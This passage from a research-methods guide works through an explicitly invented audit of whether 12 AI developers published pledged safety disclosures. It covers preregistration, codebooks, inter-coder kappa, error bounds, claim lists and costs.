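The code would let readers see what the firm counted as "running Ollama" and whether it counted each computer once. They couldn't check whether the logs were accurate or complete, but the university researcher could at least look for obvious gaps. Without that researcher, the study would be in the restricted tier, and the firm should present the 3% as its own unverified count. Either way, the figure covers only the computers of the firm's clients.

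The preregistration is the hardest part to verify, because the firm already has the data and could have tried several analyses before registering one. The firm should therefore describe in the preregistration what it had already looked at, as Vaccaro recommends for experiments with AI agents.

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, gives a real example of a statement of unmet commitments. Le reviewed 151 works and advises anyone writing such a review to report the wording, date and number of results of every search. Le admits that "this version does not meet its own standard" and proposes releasing the full search record later.

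Le's review also rates a claim as "moderate" at most when Le had only an abstract or a structured record of the work behind it, even if the full text might support the claim well. Researchers who use confidential data could set the same limit on each finding that outsiders can't check.

Le's statement doesn't explain why the search record is missing. A list of search terms is hardly confidential, so the reason may be lack of time. Readers need the reason to judge whether the authors couldn't publish the record or just hadn't done it yet, in which case readers can ask them for it.

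## How would a careful study be run from start to finish?

Suppose 12 AI developers have each signed a pledge to publish 20 safety disclosures, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, and a small team wants to know whether they did. This example and its results are invented, but the task is similar to one Wang and colleagues carried out when they scored 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. The team has to fill in a table of 240 cells, one for each disclosure by each developer, marking each cell as published or not.

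### Before anyone looks at the data

The team writes out its full question, which is whether each of the 12 signatories had published each of the 20 disclosures by 30 June 2026. The sample includes every signatory, so nobody can add or drop a company because of its score. A disclosure counts as published if it is on a page that anyone can read without an account. The question doesn't cover whether a company does what it describes, or whether its models are safe.

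Writing down these exclusions limits what the team can claim later. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this for the same reason. The guidance covers automated tests of AI models, but the advice works equally well for a scorecard.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. They ask evaluators to state a project's purpose separately from what it measures. If the hypothetical team wants to tell legislators whether developers keep voluntary pledges, it needs an accurate total more than an accurate ranking.

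The next step is to write the codebook. The rule for test results might read: "Test results count as published if a public page gives the result of at least one test for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, for the developer's most capable released model on 30 June 2026. A statement that the developer ran such tests doesn't count."

The invented team borrows its labels from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 AI agents in 45 fields each. They used "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. The team counts both as not published, but only "None" would justify writing that a developer has no such document.

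Two coders then try the codebook on three companies that didn't sign the pledge. One coder accepts "outside experts tested our model" as a disclosure of outside testing, while the other requires the experts' names, so the team adds a rule. PREP-Eval puts pilots after registration and has evaluators document any changes. Piloting before registration suits a codebook better, because the team can register rules it has already tried out, and piloting on companies outside the sample reveals nothing about the result.

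The team then registers the codebook, a list of the signatories' documents it has already read, and these commitments:

- The main result is the share of the 240 disclosures that the team finds.
- The team will write "fewer than half" or "more than half" only if this holds after allowing for pages it may have missed.
- It will describe one developer as ahead of another only if they differ by at least four of the 20 disclosures.
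- The coders' kappa must reach 0.80. If it doesn't, the team rewrites the unclear rules and tests them on two more outside companies, and two new coders label all 240 cells. If they fall short too, the team publishes no total and no ranking, only the disclosures on which the coders agreed for at least 11 of the 12 developers.

The second commitment follows an idea in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. The standard asks developers to state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance.

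### Collecting and labeling

Both coders separately search every developer's website and save a dated copy of each relevant page. They pool the copies, and then each labels all 240 cells alone, copying out the sentence that supports each "published" label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) similarly keeps a supporting quotation and a source with each record. Because both coders label from the same pages, they disagree only about how to read them, but kappa can't reveal a page that both missed.

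Many teams save time by having a second person check the first person's labels. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each criterion and two others review the scores. Staufer and colleagues' reviewers found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%), while Wang and colleagues' two independent scorers disagreed on 24% of theirs. The tasks were different, but a reviewer who can see the first label is probably inclined to accept it. The invented team couldn't calculate a meaningful kappa this way.

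The team also keeps a deviation log. An entry might read, "14 July. One developer has deleted its policy page, so we are using the copy saved on 30 June. This affects three labels. Neither coder had labeled this developer yet."

### A kappa of 0.79

Each coder marks 96 of the 240 cells (40%) as published, and they agree on 216 cells (90%). By chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the cells, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.79. The team needed 0.80, and one more agreement would have been enough.

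The team could now "fix" the result in several ways:

| Shortcut | What the team could then write | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Round to one decimal | "Kappa was 0.8" | The miss |
| Talk over one disputed cell and count it as agreed | "Kappa was 0.80" | That one of the labels is no longer independent |
| Report raw agreement only | "Coders agreed on 90% of cells" | That chance alone would give 52% |
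| Drop the disclosure with the most disagreements (six of the 24) | "Kappa was 0.84" | That the study now covers 19 promises, without the vaguest one |
| Cite Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667 | "Agreement was acceptable" | That the team had set a higher one |

None of these shortcuts would harm the data much, because labels with a kappa of 0.79 are practically as good as labels with a kappa of 0.80. Another equally careful pair of coders could easily have reached 0.75 or 0.85. But a team that takes one of these shortcuts can't truthfully report that it met a threshold fixed in advance.

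Under the plan, the team finds that most disagreements involve three disclosures, rewrites the labeling rules for them, and tests the new rules on two more outside companies. Two new coders, who haven't seen the first labels, then label all 240 cells from the saved pages. Relabeling only those three disclosures would take less work, but it would probably raise kappa even if the new rules were no better, because some of the original disagreement was due to chance and wouldn't repeat.

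The new coders agree on 226 cells, and each again marks 96 as published, so kappa is 0.88. Some of the improvement may come from the fact that the team wrote the new rules with these pages in mind, so it reports both kappas. The coders discuss the 14 cells they disagree on and settle eight as published, for a total of 97 published cells.

A team that lacked the resources for a second round of labeling could publish its first labels and state that they missed the threshold, as Joshi and colleagues did in their audit of interpretability papers. It would have to log this as a departure from its plan.

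### Replies from the companies and an outside rerun

The team sends each developer its 20 labels with the supporting quotations and gives it four weeks to object, as Staufer and colleagues did. Only 23% of the companies they contacted responded at all, and they got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The invented team hears from three of its 12 developers. These developers point to three pages that were public before the cutoff but that both searchers had missed, which raises the total to 100. They also send two pages from July, which the team mentions in the report but doesn't count.

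Companies report missing points but have no reason to report undeserved ones, so their replies correct only the errors that lowered their scores. Only the companies that reply benefit. The team therefore publishes the first coders' labels, the second coders' labels, the settled labels and the final labels in separate columns, so readers can see that three points came from replies.

Finally, a researcher at another institution receives the saved pages, labels and scripts, and checks that they reproduce the figure of 100 of 240 and both kappas. The team then posts its final report next to the registered plan and explains every departure from it. Carro and colleagues describe posting a plan before collecting data and a report after the analysis as the desirable minimum.

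### How much of the ranking survives?

The study covers all 12 signatories, so it has no sampling error, but its labels can still be wrong. The team had missed a page in three of the 60 cells (5%) for the developers that replied. If it missed pages at the same rate for the other nine developers, they have published nine more disclosures than it found, and the true total is about 109 of 240 (45%).

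Three misses in 60 cells are also compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 14%. At 14%, the total would be about 125, or 52%. The rate for the nine companies that didn't reply is probably lower, because companies with missing pages have more reason to reply. But the team had promised to write "fewer than half" only if this held after allowing for missed pages, so it can't write that, though it can write that it found 42%.

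Labeling errors matter more for the ranking because each developer has only 20 cells. The table shows how often two developers with the same number of published disclosures would appear to differ if each label independently had a 5% or 15% chance of being wrong.

| Apparent gap | 5% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 69% | 82% |
| 2 or more | 25% | 50% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 26% |
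| 4 or more | 1% | 12% |

The four-point rule works well if 5% of labels are wrong, but much less well at 15%, which is a plausible rate. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had 26 pairs of people extract data from medical studies and found errors in about 17% of items, even when two people worked independently (*Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*). Those items were probably harder than yes-or-no questions about a web page.

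Suppose developers A, C and D published 15, 13 and 10 disclosures. Under the four-point rule, A is ahead of D, but C isn't clearly behind A or ahead of D. A numbered ranking can't show this, so the team lists the developers alphabetically with their scores and prints the rule underneath.

### The claim list

Before writing the abstract, the team lists every sentence that contains a number or a comparison, along with its evidence and limits. The list also covers the blog post and the headline. Vishwarupe and colleagues' claim inventory does something similar for a paper's safety claims.

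| Sentence | Evidence | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| "We found 100 of the 240 disclosures (42%)." | Final labels and the script that adds them up | That the other 140 don't exist |
| "Two coders agreed on 226 of 240 cells (kappa 0.88) after a first round at 0.79." | Both rounds of labels, from before any discussion | That the labels are correct |
| "Developer A published more of the disclosures than developer D." | Scores of 15 and 10; the four-point rule | That A's models are safer |
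| "Three developers replied, and we changed three labels." | The replies and the deviation log | That the other nine accept their scores |

*The Agent Incident Registry* is a good model for the last column. It records a selection of publicly disclosed incidents and warns that they can't be used to calculate failure rates.

A claim list also catches small errors. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 interviews and 101,843 test results in its abstract, but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in its text. The differences don't affect the paper's conclusions, but a list that linked both sets of figures to the same file would have exposed the mismatch.

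Their evaluation cards are a useful way to present such a list. A card combines what is public about an AI test score: what the test measures, how somebody ran it and who reported the result. Readers can trace a score down through five levels, from a family of tests to the exact metric. The invented team could let readers go from the total to a developer, a disclosure, a saved page and the quoted sentence. The cards also have a summary for nontechnical readers with three fields, which the team could fill in like this:

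- **What it measures:** whether 12 developers had published what they pledged to publish by 30 June 2026.
- **Main caveat:** the team may have missed pages.
- **Intended for:** judging whether developers keep pledges to disclose, not choosing a safe model.

When Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to existing test results, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The cards may miss some preregistrations, because software fills in most of the cards from other databases, which may not record such links.

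### Four versions of one claim

The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. NIST, the US standards agency, goes further. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft with a section on analyzing and reporting them. The team requires each version of its claim to state who, what and when, and to use the word "found".

| Where | Wording |
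|---|---|
| Paper | "By 30 June 2026, 12 AI developers had pledged 240 safety disclosures, and we found 100 of them (42%) on public pages. We may have missed others, and estimate the true share at about 45%." |
| Abstract | "As of 30 June 2026, we found 42% of the safety disclosures that 12 AI developers had pledged to publish. We did not assess how safe their models are." |
| Blog post | "Twelve AI developers pledged to publish 20 kinds of safety information each. We searched their public pages up to 30 June 2026 and found 42% of it. Some may be there that we missed, and publishing it doesn't make a model safe." |
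| Headline | "As of June, researchers could find 42% of the safety disclosures 12 AI firms promised" |
| Overclaim | "AI companies break most of their safety promises" |

The overclaimed headline is half as long and would probably get more readers. But it replaces the 12 signatories with AI companies in general, disclosures with safety promises, and "not found" with "broken", although the pledge had no deadline. Even "most" is uncertain, because the true total of disclosures made could be slightly above half.

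### What it costs, and what a small team should keep

One person who searched for and labeled each cell once, at ten minutes per cell, would need 40 hours. The extra steps might take this long:

| Step | Extra hours |
|---|---|
| Pilot on three outside companies | 20 |
| Writing and registering the plan | 10 |
| Saving pages | 5 |
| Second coder, and settling disagreements | 45 |
| Second round after the missed threshold | 60 |
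| Companies' replies | 15 |
| Preparing the package, and the outside rerun | 15 |
| Claim list | 5 |

By these rough guesses, the careful study takes about 155 hours without the second round and 215 with it, or four to five times as long as the quick one. Research on preregistration fits this only partly. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers who had preregistered studies tended to report more stress and longer projects, but also better-considered plans. But van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered studies didn't take longer to publish.

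The second coder is the largest regular expense, and the evidence that a second coder improves accuracy is mixed. Saldanha and colleagues found that two independent extractors needed 142 minutes per study, compared with about 90 for one extractor and a checker, and made about as many errors. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper's *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (2017) describes an earlier comparison in which independent extraction took 49 minutes longer and had 21.7 percentage points fewer errors. It suggests using two independent extractors only for the data that the conclusions depend on.

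AI can reduce the work. In *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction*, people using AI extracted 91% of items correctly, compared with 89% without it, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. For a small team, the safest use is searching for pages, because a person can quickly check whether a page contains the disclosure. If AI also does the labeling, the International Network recommends checking its labels against human judgments on a representative sample.

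A team that can't afford everything should start with the cheap steps that it can't do later:

1. Save every page, with the supporting sentence. Once a company deletes a page, nobody can check the label.
2. Register the question, codebook, cutoff date and threshold before labeling. A plan from after the labeling is worth little.
3. Write the claim list. It takes an afternoon and directly affects what the public reads.
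4. Have a second person label 60 random cells from the saved pages, which takes about five hours. That is too few cells to distinguish a kappa of 0.7 from one of 0.85, but enough to find rules that two people read differently. If the team had registered a threshold of 0.80, it should describe this as a check on the codebook and not as passing the threshold.
5. Ask the companies for corrections, mainly to find missed pages.
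6. Add the pilot, the full second coding and the outside rerun if there is money left. A team that saved its pages can still do the last two after publication, and correct its numbers if they change.
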